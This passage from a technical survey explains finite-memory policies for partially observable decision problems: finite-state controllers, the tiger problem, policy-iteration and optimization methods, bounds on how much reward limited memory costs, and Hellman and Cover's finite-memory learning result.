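Recent work also makes the quality of the memory a choice. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a consumer who sees how much money is available but not whether a change in income is temporary or permanent. In one version, the consumer has a memory with two states and chooses both a spending rule and a rule for updating the memory. The breeder's problem has the same pair of rules, but here they are in a diagram that economists can combine with models of saving and investment.

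In another version, the consumer stores a numerical estimate and later recalls it with a random error. The consumer chooses r, the standard deviation of this error, and pays a cost of 1/r in each period, so halving r doubles the cost. Benthall and Lujan compare this to a firm paying for cloud storage. They expect the two-state memory to increase the consumer's lifetime reward, but they solve neither version and leave efficient solution methods to future work.

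They argue that a POMDP cannot represent this costly memory. That is true if the agent acts on its belief state, because updating a belief assumes the agent remembers the previous one perfectly. But a modeler can represent costly memory by adding the recall error and its cost to the memory-augmented problem and allowing only memoryless policies, so that the consumer has no other access to the past.

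## Finite-state controllers: evaluating and improving a policy with limited memory

A policy for an influence diagram usually has a separate table for each decision, so it ends after the last decision. A finite-state controller applies the same rules at every step and can run indefinitely. Researchers call its memory states nodes, and exactly one is active at any time.

### What a controller is worth

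The classic form of controller has two sets of probabilities:

- ψ(a | n) is the probability of taking action a in node n.
- η(n′ | n, a, o) is the probability of moving to node n′ after taking action a in node n and observing o.

The first is the reading rule and the second is the writing rule. In this form the action depends only on the node, so an observation can affect the next action only by changing the node.

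Let V(n, s) be the expected discounted reward from now on when the controller is in node n and the hidden state is s. Then

V(n, s) = Σₐ ψ(a | n) × [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) η(n′ | n, a, o) V(n′, s′)]

where the inner sum runs over every next state s′, observation o and next node n′. The value of a pair is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the pair that comes next. There is one equation for each pair of node and hidden state, so a controller with 5 nodes in a problem with 2 states has 10 equations and 10 unknowns. With the controller fixed, the equations are linear, and a computer can solve them exactly.

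These values are for the controller's designer. The agent never sees s and doesn't need the values to act. If the agent starts with belief b, node n is worth the weighted average Σₛ b(s) V(n, s), and the agent should start in the node where this average is highest.

### Listening for a tiger

A standard test case comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At each step it can listen or open a door. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After either door opens, the tiger moves to a random door, the problem starts again, and the next growl carries no information about the tiger's location. The discount factor here is 0.95.

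The simplest sensible controller has one node and always listens. Its value satisfies V = −1 + 0.95V, so V = −20.

Another controller listens once and then opens the door opposite the growl. Opening earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so V = −1 + 0.95 × (−6.5) + 0.95² V, which gives about −73.6, worse than never opening a door.

The best controller for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is has five nodes. It keeps track of which side is ahead in growls and opens a door when the lead reaches two:

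| Node | Action | Next node after a left growl | Next node after a right growl | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Listen | Left by one | Right by one | 19.37 | 19.37 |
| Left by one | Listen | Left by two | Even | 24.70 | 3.01 |
| Right by one | Listen | Even | Right by two | 3.01 | 24.70 |
| Left by two | Open the right door | Even | Even | 28.40 | −81.60 |
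| Right by two | Open the left door | Even | Even | −81.60 | 28.40 |

The two sides are mirror images, so three equations are enough. Let E be the value when the growls are even, C the value when the correct side leads by one, and W the value when the wrong side does:

- E = −1 + 0.95 × (0.85C + 0.15W)
- C = −1 + 0.95 × (0.85 × (10 + 0.95E) + 0.15E)
- W = −1 + 0.95 × (0.85E + 0.15 × (−100 + 0.95E))

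Substituting the last two into the first gives E ≈ 19.37. A lead of two makes the agent 97% sure of the tiger's side. Waiting for a lead of three takes seven nodes and yields only about 16.26, because the extra listening reduces the reward by more than the avoided mistakes increase it. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if growls indicated the correct side only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which takes eleven nodes.

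### Letting the action depend on the latest observation

The free finite-memory policies described earlier choose an action from the memory state and the latest observation together. Engineers call a machine of this kind a Mealy machine, and one whose output depends on the node alone a Moore machine. Recent papers such as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) define a finite-state controller as the Mealy kind. For the tiger, it needs only four memory states to produce the same behavior:

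| Memory state | After a left growl | After a right growl |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Listen, store "even" | Listen, store "even" |
| Even | Listen, store "left by one" | Listen, store "right by one" |
| Left by one | Open the right door, store "fresh start" | Listen, store "even" |
| Right by one | Listen, store "even" | Open the left door, store "fresh start" |

The agent no longer needs a node for a lead of two, because it opens the door as soon as it hears the deciding growl. It does need the "fresh start" node, or it would count the meaningless growl that follows an opened door. Four nodes fit in two bits, while five need three.

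Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs*, prove that the best Mealy controller with N nodes is at least as good as the best Moore controller with N nodes. A Mealy controller can copy a Moore controller of the same size by ignoring the latest observation when it acts. The gap can be large. For example, a policy that depends only on the current observation needs one Mealy node but may need a Moore node for every observation.

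### Policy iteration: growing the controller

There are 12⁸, or about 430 million, deterministic four-state tables for the tiger problem, so checking them all is already slow, and larger problems are out of reach. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, a paper that dates from 1998, instead improves a controller step by step. The method, called policy iteration, alternates between solving the value equations and improving the controller. To improve it, the algorithm considers every candidate node, meaning an action plus a choice of existing node to follow each observation, and keeps the candidates that are best at some belief. Then it handles each one as follows:

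1. If the candidate is the same as an existing node, leave that node alone.
2. If it is at least as good as an existing node in every hidden state, overwrite that node with it.
3. Otherwise, add it as a new node.

Finally, the algorithm deletes old nodes that are no longer best anywhere, unless a surviving node leads to them.

The tiger problem shows why adding nodes helps. The controller starts as a single node that always listens, which is worth −20. The first round adds two nodes that open a door and then listen forever. Opening the right-hand door and then listening forever is worth −9 if the tiger is on the left and −119 if it is on the right, so it beats always listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure the tiger is on the left. The second round adds two nodes that listen once more, open a door if the growl confirms a suspicion, and otherwise listen forever. After these two rounds,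 an agent that starts with no information still does no better than by always listening.

In the third round, one candidate node listens and then moves to whichever of those two new nodes matches the growl. It is worth −14.84 wherever the tiger is, so it replaces the original node. The nodes that used to move to the original node, which listened forever, now move to this better one, and together they form the five-node controller above. Solving the value equations again gives the controller a value of 19.37.

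Hansen proves that each round makes the controller at least as good at every belief and better at some belief, unless it is already optimal. After finitely many rounds, the controller is within any chosen distance of the optimum. Policy iteration therefore can't get stuck in a local optimum, but the controller can grow very fast. On a maze with 20 states, 6 actions and 8 observations, it went from 1 node to 5 in a fraction of a second and then to 172 in two minutes. The third round ran for 20 hours without finishing, because 172 nodes give 6 × 172⁸ candidate nodes, more than four billion billion, which was too many even for software that discards most of them early.

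Many of these nodes are useful only at beliefs the agent will never have. Even on the tiger problem, the algorithm keeps refining such nodes after finding the right five, and Kaelbling and colleagues warn that the more precisely it compares values, the longer it takes to converge. Hansen's second algorithm searches forward from the agent's actual starting belief and adds a node only if it helps there. On the same maze, it found a 96-node controller with a value of 52.2, compared with 34.3 for the 172-node controller. It ran out of computer memory before it could show how close this was to the best possible value.

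### Bounded policy iteration: improving a controller of fixed size

The alternative is to limit the number of nodes and adjust their probabilities. Hansen (2012), in *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describes the best-known method of this kind, Poupart and Boutilier's bounded policy iteration. It takes one node at a time and looks for new action and transition probabilities that raise the node's value by the same amount ε in every hidden state. The search is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly:

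maximize ε, subject to V(n, s) + ε ≤ the right-hand side of the value equation, for every state s

The new probabilities for node n are the unknowns, and the values V(n′, s′) on the right-hand side stay fixed at their current levels. If ε is positive, the algorithm adopts the new probabilities, solves the value equations again and moves to another node.

This step never lowers the value of any node in any state. It stops making progress when no node can improve in every state at once, even if a change would help a great deal in the states that matter. The algorithm then tries adding nodes. For each node, the linear program also gives a tangent belief, where even the best possible next step would not beat the node's current value. The algorithm checks the beliefs the agent could reach one step later from there and adds a node if that node would do better at any of them.

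This escape can fail on the tiger problem. The controller again starts with one node that always listens. Every belief between 10% and 90% is tangent, and which one the algorithm uses depends on the software. If the software returns 50%, the agent would be 85% sure after one growl. Opening a door then and listening forever afterward is worth −25.5, which is worse than the −20 from always listening, so the algorithm adds no nodes and stops. If the software returns 90%, a confirming growl makes the agent 98% sure, opening is worthwhile, and the controller grows.

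A later variant gives more weight to the situations the agent is likely to meet from its starting belief and accepts small losses elsewhere. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2009) explain in *Optimizing fixed-size stochastic controllers for POMDPs and decentralized POMDPs* that this gives up the guarantee that the value never falls, but it can help a lot in practice. On Tag, a problem with 870 states in which a robot chases an opponent, the original method scored −9.18 with 940 nodes after more than 16 hours, while the variant scored −6.65 with 17 nodes in about four minutes.

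Hansen's 2012 paper deals with speed. The linear program has a variable for every combination of action, observation and next node, so it grows with the controller. On Hallway, a robot navigation problem, each node of a 300-node controller has 31,505 probabilities, but on average only about 100 of them are above zero. The sparse version starts from those few and adds others only when they could help. It makes the same improvement in each round, 20 to 80 times faster at 300 nodes on the four test problems. Because the improvements are the same, it does nothing to avoid the local optima. (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, adapt bounded policy iteration to agents that want to avoid bad outcomes, not just do well on average.)

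### Gradients, nonlinear programs and likelihood

Three other methods adjust all the nodes together. The most direct is gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the value, then moves all the probabilities in the direction that raises the value fastest. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) report in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that their search methods handle large problems well but slow down quickly as the controller grows. They therefore recommend these methods for large problems in which a fairly simple policy does almost as well as the best one.

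Small enough steps raise the value until no small change helps, but the resulting controller may still be poor. Suppose a tiger controller has many nodes that all listen, and it moves between them regardless of the growls. Its value is −20. Opening a door slightly more often in any node lowers the value, because the node carries no information about the tiger. Making the moves depend on the growls doesn't help either, because every node does the same thing. The one-bit note had the same problem, and adding more nodes of the same kind doesn't fix it.

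Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein instead formulate the whole problem as a nonlinear program and use a general-purpose optimizer. They treat both the probabilities and the values V(n, s) as unknowns, and maximize the value at the starting belief subject to the value equations. The program is nonlinear because these constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. Its global optimum is the best controller of the chosen size, and unlike basic bounded policy iteration, the method uses the starting belief. But finding the global optimum is usually impractical, and standard software returns a local optimum that depends on the starting point of the search.

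Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein applied the same approach to Mealy controllers. On Tag, a two-node Mealy controller averaged −6.65 and a two-node Moore controller averaged −13.94. The best method in their comparison scored −5.87, but its policy used 818 vectors. On a network problem with 90 states, a seven-node Mealy controller slightly outscored a leading belief-based solver that used 5,434 vectors.

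The last method is the expectation-maximization procedure that Wu and colleagues used for influence diagrams. A controller has no final step, so Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart (2012), in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization*, draw a random time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ and count only the reward at that time, rescaled to a probability of success. The probability of drawing a given time falls by a factor of γ with each step, just as discounting reduces rewards, so maximizing the probability of success also maximizes the controller's discounted value.

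A standard round never lowers the value, but the procedure can still get stuck, as it did on influence diagrams. On three small problems, Toussaint and colleagues matched or nearly matched the scores of earlier optimization methods but needed larger controllers, which they attribute to local optima. Their method was more useful on bigger problems. On an 84-state problem about helping people with dementia wash their hands, it averaged 984 in about 11 minutes, against an upper bound of 1,052. The earlier methods ran out of memory, and a leading belief-based solver hadn't finished after 12 hours. On a 33-state problem, however, it averaged −9, and its best run reached only 2.25, compared with 2.53 for the belief-based solver.

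Their controllers also have levels, with upper nodes that call groups of lower nodes. For example, suppose a task requires the sequence A, B, C three times, then D. A flat controller needs ten nodes, one per step, while a two-level controller needs four at each level. The method found a working two-level controller, but it split the task into "A-B-C" and "D-A-B-C" instead of the obvious "A-B-C" and "D".

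### Searching with more memory than the solution needs

All the fixed-size methods require someone to choose the number of memory states. Lusena and colleagues found that a search can do better with more states than the minimum the best policy needs. They searched for free finite-memory policies in ten small POMDPs using local search, which repeatedly changes one entry in the table and keeps any improvement; simulated annealing, as in the carcinoid study; and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of policies. They ran each method 100 times at each memory size and counted how often it found the best policy for that size, which they knew from an exhaustive search.

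Their main example is McCallum's maze, a small navigation task. The best policy without memory is worth 7.63. With two memory states the best is worth 11.27, and more states can't improve on that. The searches found the best policy this often:

| Memory states | Local search | Simulated annealing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 72% | 36% |
| 3 | 57% | 87% | 30% |
| 4 | 63% | 90% | 32% |

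Lusena and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. Extra memory states add dimensions to the space of policies, so a search that would otherwise get stuck at a poor local optimum may be able to keep improving.

They describe the effect as consistent across all ten problems and all three methods, but their own results are more mixed. The genetic algorithm didn't benefit in this maze, and in another its success rate fell from 10% with two states to 1% with seven. On a small grid problem, the rate for simulated annealing fell from 24% with two states to 4% with four. (Some of the problems may need more than two states, in which case the larger memories also had a higher target to reach.)

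Extra memory also makes each run slower, and an alternative is to run the search again with less memory. Two local searches with two memory states have a 56% chance of at least one success, about the same as one search with three. Two runs of simulated annealing with two states have a 92% chance, better than one run with four. Spare memory is therefore worth having only if it doesn't slow the search too much, and Lusena and colleagues' success rates don't measure the slowdown. Toussaint and colleagues saw the opposite effect with their method, which tended to get stuck more often when a flat controller had too many nodes.

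### Recent controllers: larger problems and exact checks

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) lists two limitations of finite-state controllers: optimization finds only a local optimum for any fixed memory size, and performance depends heavily on the size chosen. An exact search is possible if the controller is deterministic and has a fixed size. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) does this by searching for a memoryless policy in the memory-augmented problem, but the search can become very slow as the problem grows.

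The largest gains in scale have come from separating the search for a controller from its evaluation. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. They train a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers, on simulated runs of the known model.
2. They train a second network to imitate the first while carrying only one of a few memory states from step to step, and read the controller's tables off it.
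3. They calculate the controller's exact value with a version of the value equation above.

The exact calculation isn't practical for the original network, because its memory has infinitely many possible values. A three-node controller in a problem with 520,000 hidden states has about 1.6 million pairs of node and state, which is manageable. Hudák and colleagues compared their controllers with SAYNT, a leading solver that combines belief states with a search over controllers. Both had about 30 minutes on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Higher scores are better, and the scores in the last two rows are probabilities of reaching a goal:

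| Problem | Hidden states | SAYNT | Neural network (estimated) | Three-node controller (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

SAYNT is clearly better on Rocks, where it benefits from using the full model, but on the large problems it barely improves on a memoryless starting policy. The exact calculation guarantees that a controller earns the stated score, but it doesn't show how much better another controller could be. Nobody knows the best possible scores for the large problems.

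Hudák and colleagues also looked for a single controller that works across hundreds or thousands of versions of a problem, judged by its worst result. After each round, they find the version on which the current controller does worst and add it to the training set. On a problem with 262,000 states and 400 versions, their controllers averaged −87 in the worst case, against −2,114 for the previous method, which was limited to one node at that size. The previous method still did better on the smallest problems. In one task, the controller fell further behind the original neural network as that network improved. When the researchers let the imitating network keep continuous memory, it matched the original, so the limit on memory caused the gap.

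Even a controller with three nodes can be hard to understand, because each node may have a table with thousands of rows, one for each observation. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces these tables with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. Each node gets one tree for choosing the action and another for choosing the next node. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in a random cell of a maze and sees only which directions are open. In the first node, it goes up and then left until the second tree's questions ("Can I go down?", "Can I go left?") show that it is in one of two cells that each have a unique pattern of walls. The mouse then knows where it is and switches to the second node, which takes it to the target.

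The conversion takes seconds and changes neither the policy nor the number of nodes, so it doesn't make a controller better or easier to find. It made the rules for changing nodes 13.5 times smaller on average on one set of benchmarks and 5.5 times smaller on another. The rules for choosing actions became only about 1.7 times smaller on both. The rules for changing nodes shrink more because their tables must cover combinations of the current observation and the next one, while the action depends only on the current one.

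## How much memory a problem needs

A controller with limited memory can earn less than an agent that remembers everything for two reasons. The search may have missed a better controller of the same size, or no better one may exist. Kutay and colleagues isolate the second reason with the memory-performance gap:

D(B) = V* − V*(B)

Here V* is the best expected discounted reward achievable with the full history, and V*(B) is the best achievable with B bits of memory. In the one-bit note, the gap between them is 0.5 with no memory, 0.15 with one bit and zero with two. For the pig breeder, it is about 2 kroner with no memory and zero with one chalk mark. In the tiger problem, two bits are enough to close the gap.

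These problems are small enough to solve completely. For larger ones, Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, so every B-bit policy loses at least that much.

### When a small memory must lose reward

The bound starts from beliefs that demand different actions. The analyst picks a time step t and sorts beliefs into N groups so that, for any given observation, each group has a different best action. Beliefs for which several actions are about equally good stay out of the groups. Kutay and colleagues call such a sorting a decision witness. A policy with B bits then loses at least

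γᵗ × η × P × (H − I − 1) ÷ log₂ N

- η is the smallest loss from taking any action other than the group's best one.
- P is the probability that the agent's belief at step t falls into one of the groups.
- H is the uncertainty about the group, in bits, that remains after the current observation.
- I is the most that any B-bit memory could reduce this uncertainty, so it is never more than B.

The last factor is a lower limit on how often the agent picks the wrong group. It comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of uncertainty. The "− 1" is slack in that inequality, and if the whole expression is negative, the bound is zero.

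Memory therefore has little value if mistakes do little harm or the difficult beliefs rarely arise. It has no value at this step if the current observation identifies the group, because H is then zero. P can depend on the policy, since an agent may be able to avoid difficult situations. A bound on the gap itself must use the policy that minimizes the expression.

### Following a target around a ring

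Kutay and colleagues' main example has an exact answer. A target moves around a ring of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. At each step it moves one place forward, one place back or stays put, with equal probability. The agent guesses the target's position at every step and earns 1 for each correct guess. It sees the position at the start and 20% of the time after that. Otherwise it sees only how the target just moved. The discount factor is 0.9.

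An agent with full memory always knows the position, because it can add up the movements since the last position reading. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

An agent with no memory is right at the start and whenever it sees the position. When it sees only a movement, all eight positions are equally likely, so it is right one time in eight. Its average reward after the start is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3 per step. The discounted weights of those later steps add up to 9, so its total discounted reward is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, a loss of 6.3.

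With two bits, the agent can store the remainder when the position is divided by 4. It updates the remainder after each movement, which narrows the target to two positions, such as 1 and 5. It is right half the time when it sees only a movement, so its overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6 and it earns 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, a loss of 3.6. No other two-bit memory can do better, because for any given movement reading, four memory states lead to at most four different guesses among eight equally likely positions.

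| Memory | Chance of being right after a movement reading | Total value | Actual gap | Lower bound from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/8 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 bit | 1/4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 bits | 1/2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the sum of the general formula's bounds over all steps. With two bits of memory, this sum is zero, even though the true loss is more than a third of the total value. So a bound of zero from the general formula doesn't mean that the memory is large enough. Kutay and colleagues get the exact gap by replacing Fano's inequality with the counting argument above.

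The third bit is worth more than the first two together. In the one-bit note, the first bit is worth 0.35 and the second 0.15. Extra memory therefore does not always have diminishing returns.

The choice of groups matters as much as their number. Four pairs of neighbors (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) would also fit in two bits. But if the agent knows only that the target is at 0 or 1 and then sees it move forward, the target is now at 1 or 2, which belong to different pairs, so the agent can't tell which pair to write next. Remainders avoid this because the old remainder and the movement always determine the new one.

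### Keeping a window of recent observations

The simplest answer to what a memory should preserve is the last N observations and actions. This requires no model of the problem. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, study an agent that treats each possible window as if it were the true state and learns the value of each action from experience. They prove that the learned values settle down if the hidden state has a stable long-run distribution and the agent keeps trying every action in every window. The resulting policy's expected loss, counted from when the first window is full, is at most

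2C ÷ (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Lₜ

where C is the largest cost the agent can face in one step. Lₜ measures what is missing from the window. Imagine an observer who starts from a fixed guess about the hidden state N steps ago and updates it using only the window. Lₜ is the expected distance between this observer's belief and the true belief, under whichever policy makes it largest. The distance is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

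If Lₜ has the same value L at every step, the bound is 2CL ÷ (1 − γ)², or 200CL with a discount factor of 0.9. When costs lie between 0 and C, no policy can lose more than 10C at that discount factor, so the bound is useful only if L is below 0.05.

Short windows therefore work when the observer's belief quickly approaches the true one whatever the initial guess, a property called filter stability. It can arise because the hidden state changes so randomly that old information goes stale, or because recent observations reveal the state well enough by themselves. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use a test that combines both:

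α = (1 − overlap of transitions) × (2 − overlap of observations) < 1

To find the overlap of transitions, the test compares the next-state probabilities from two different states under the same action, takes the smaller probability for each next state and adds these up. It uses the pair of states and the action with the smallest total. The overlap of observations works the same way. If α is below 1, the expected distance after N steps is at most 2αᴺ, provided the initial guess doesn't rule out anything possible. This bound falls below 0.05 after 6 steps if α is 0.5, and after 36 steps if α is 0.9.

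The pig problem fails this condition. Without an injection, an ill pig is ill next month with probability 0.90 and a healthy one with probability 0.20, so the overlap is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The vet's test also has an overlap of 0.30, which makes α = 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19. Yet a breeder who uses only the latest test result loses 2 of 729 kroner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for old observations to lose relevance quickly.

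The test always fails if some hidden fact never changes, because the overlap of transitions is then zero. A window can still work if new observations keep revealing the fact, but it can fail completely if they don't. Suppose the agent in the one-bit note has to wait 100 steps for its question, with nothing to see or do. A window of the last 50 steps is blank by then, so the agent guesses and earns 0.5. An agent that stored *a* in a single bit still earns 0.85.

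Old observations can also matter because they are as informative as new ones. In another of Kutay and colleagues' examples, the agent guesses a hidden label, 0 or 1, from noisy copies of it. The agent also sees how many copies have arrived since the label was last redrawn, which is never more than seven. Its best guess depends on how many of those copies were 1s, and three bits can hold that count. If the agent instead uses the three bits to store the previous three copies, even with the current copy it cannot distinguish 0000001, where the best guess is 0, from 1110001, where it is 1.

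Even where windows work, they can waste memory. In the ring example, each extra observation in the window cuts the loss by 28%. But an observation has 11 possible values (eight positions and three movements), so keeping just one past observation takes four bits. An agent that does so still loses about 4.5, more than the two-bit agent that stores a remainder. To get the loss below 0.1, it would need 13 past observations, or 45 bits, while an agent that stores the position needs three bits and loses nothing. (This assumes that the window leaves out the agent's own past guesses. If it included them, the last guess would serve as a record of the position.)

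Long windows are also slow to learn from. With two observations and two actions, as in the pig problem, a window that goes back ten steps has 2²¹ (about two million) possible contents. Kara and Yüksel note that the number of samples the agent needs grows exponentially with the window's length.

### Keeping what predicts the future

A different approach is to keep whatever helps predict what comes next, however old it is. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an information state as a summary of the history that meets two conditions:

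- It predicts the expected reward of every action as well as the full history does.
- It predicts its own next value as well as the full history does.

An agent can plan as well with such a summary as with the full history. To use the summary as its memory, the agent must also be able to calculate the new summary from the old one and the latest action and observation. Otherwise, it would still need the history.

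The belief state is an information state, but some problems have simpler ones. For a machine that wears out between inspections, the agent only needs to know the machine's condition after the last inspection and how long ago that inspection was. A short window of recent history would eventually lose the inspection result.

An approximate information state may break each condition slightly. Its reward predictions can be off by up to ε, and its predicted distribution over the next summary can differ from the true one by up to δ. Subramanian and colleagues show how these errors add up over time. For the related case of merging similar states in a Markov decision process, measuring δ on the same scale from 0 to 2, they derive the bound

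loss ≤ 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) + γδR ÷ (1 − γ)²

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 20ε + 90δ. If both errors are 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. Errors in predicting the next summary cost more because they distort every later reward as well.

Unlike the window bound, this one applies to any summary that satisfies the conditions, including one learned from data. But the error limits have to hold after every possible history. A network trained to make small errors on average may still make large ones in rare situations, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

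The conditions are also stricter than good decisions require. In the third month of the pig problem, the breeder's four possible histories of test results give four different probabilities that the pig is ill, and so four different expected sale prices. An exact information state must distinguish all four histories, which takes two bits. A single chalk mark merges them into two groups, so the breeder predicts the price less accurately, but he makes the same decisions.

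### Keeping only what changes a decision

A memory that keeps only the distinctions that affect the best action can be smaller than an information state, but it has to include distinctions that affect only later actions. The breeder, for example, has to record the first test result even though it only matters in the second month.

Kutay and colleagues' method, RECAP, chooses memory states with such decisions in mind. Each memory state stands for a representative belief about the next hidden state, before the next observation arrives. At each step the agent goes through this cycle:

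1. It updates the representative belief using the new observation.
2. It chooses an action for the updated belief with a planner that looks three steps ahead.
3. It uses the model to predict the belief at the next step.
4. It stores the number of the representative closest to that prediction.

To pick the representatives, RECAP simulates the problem and collects 256 predicted beliefs. It starts with a widely spread selection, then tries replacing one representative at a time and keeps any replacement that improves a combined score. Half the score's weight goes to the reward lost by choosing actions for the representatives instead of the true beliefs. Another 30% goes to how well the stored belief follows the true one through the next update, which is where neighboring pairs failed in the ring example. The last 20% goes to how close the simulated beliefs are to their representatives.

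Kutay and colleagues tested RECAP on 11 small problems with between two and four bits of memory. They compared it with six other ways of choosing what to store, using the same memory size and the same planner. RECAP had the best average score or tied for it on nine problems, and came second on the other two. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Memory | RECAP | Best of the other methods | Window of observations | Planner with the full belief |
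|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle docking | 3 bits | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| Grid with 16 cells | 4 bits | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| Two-level grid | 4 bits | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| Aircraft identification | 2 bits | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| Network control | 3 bits | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| Noisy corridor | 3 bits | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |

On eight of the 11 problems, RECAP came within 1% of the planner that used the full belief, so a few bits of memory were nearly enough. Its largest leads were on the shuttle problem and the two grids, where observations reveal little about location and the agent has to rely on memory. Methods that only tried to represent beliefs accurately did much worse on those problems, which supports taking decisions into account when choosing what to remember.

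On the two-level grid, RECAP lost about 70% of the full-belief score. Kutay and colleagues didn't calculate a lower bound for this grid, so the loss could come from having only four bits or from choosing the wrong memory states. None of the six other methods searched directly for a controller, as policy iteration and nonlinear programming do, so the results don't show that RECAP finds better small controllers than those two algorithms.

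RECAP also has an upper bound on its loss, but the bound doesn't cover these experiments. Before each update, the method mixes the stored belief with a fixed reference belief so that no state has probability zero. The reference belief had a weight of 2% in the experiments, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires at least 64%, which would erase most of what the agent remembers.

### What is hard to compute

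Calculating the gap exactly requires finding both the best limited-memory policy, which is NP-hard, and the best full-history policy, which is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps. Lusena and colleagues point out that finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a good approximation can exist for memoryless policies only if P = NP, and for full-history policies only if P = PSPACE, which is a stronger condition.

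The difference between fixed-memory and full-history policies is larger when the problem has no last step. A computer could in principle check every deterministic controller with a fixed number of memory states. For full-history policies, Lusena and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case, although policy iteration can approach it when rewards are discounted.

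## What the best small memory keeps and ignores

General bounds on how much a small memory hurts performance are often loose, but one simple problem has an exact answer for every memory size. An agent receives a stream of noisy signals about a fixed truth and eventually has to guess what the truth is. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, and the agent has to say which after a very long series of flips. An agent with perfect recall can count the heads and go with the majority. It is wrong about 2% of the time after 100 flips, and its error rate shrinks toward zero as the flips continue.

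Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, gave the agent m memory states instead. The same writing rule applies at every flip and may involve chance, and a fixed reading rule turns the memory state into a guess. They proved that the lowest possible long-run error is

P* = [2(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹)^½ − 1] ÷ (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. The symbol γ is not a discount factor in this formula. It is the highest likelihood ratio any signal can have, divided by the lowest. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and tails has 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so γ is 2.25. With equal priors, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1.5ᵐ⁻¹ + 1) for this coin:

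| Memory states | Lowest long-run error | Error of a simple counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.055 | 0.165 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The formula holds only when γᵐ⁻¹ is at least the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller. If the agent starts out 90% sure of one answer, that ratio is 9, and an agent with three memory states should ignore the coin and accept an error of 0.10. A fourth state lowers the error only to 0.099.

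### Leaving the extreme states rarely and at random

The simple counter in the table moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and stays put if there is no state to move to. The agent guesses "60% heads" in the upper half of the states. If that guess is right, the agent spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below it, so with four states the times are in the proportions 1 : 1.5 : 2.25 : 3.375. Guesses are wrong 40% of the time in the two middle states and 23% of the time in the two extreme states.

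It is therefore best for the agent to be in an extreme state when it has to guess. Hellman and Cover have the agent ignore most of the evidence that would move it out of one. Suppose it leaves the top state on only one in 100 tails, chosen at random, and leaves the bottom state on only one in 100 heads, chosen the same way. It then spends very little time in the middle states, but the ratio between the two extremes is still 3.375 to 1, so the overall error falls to 0.23.

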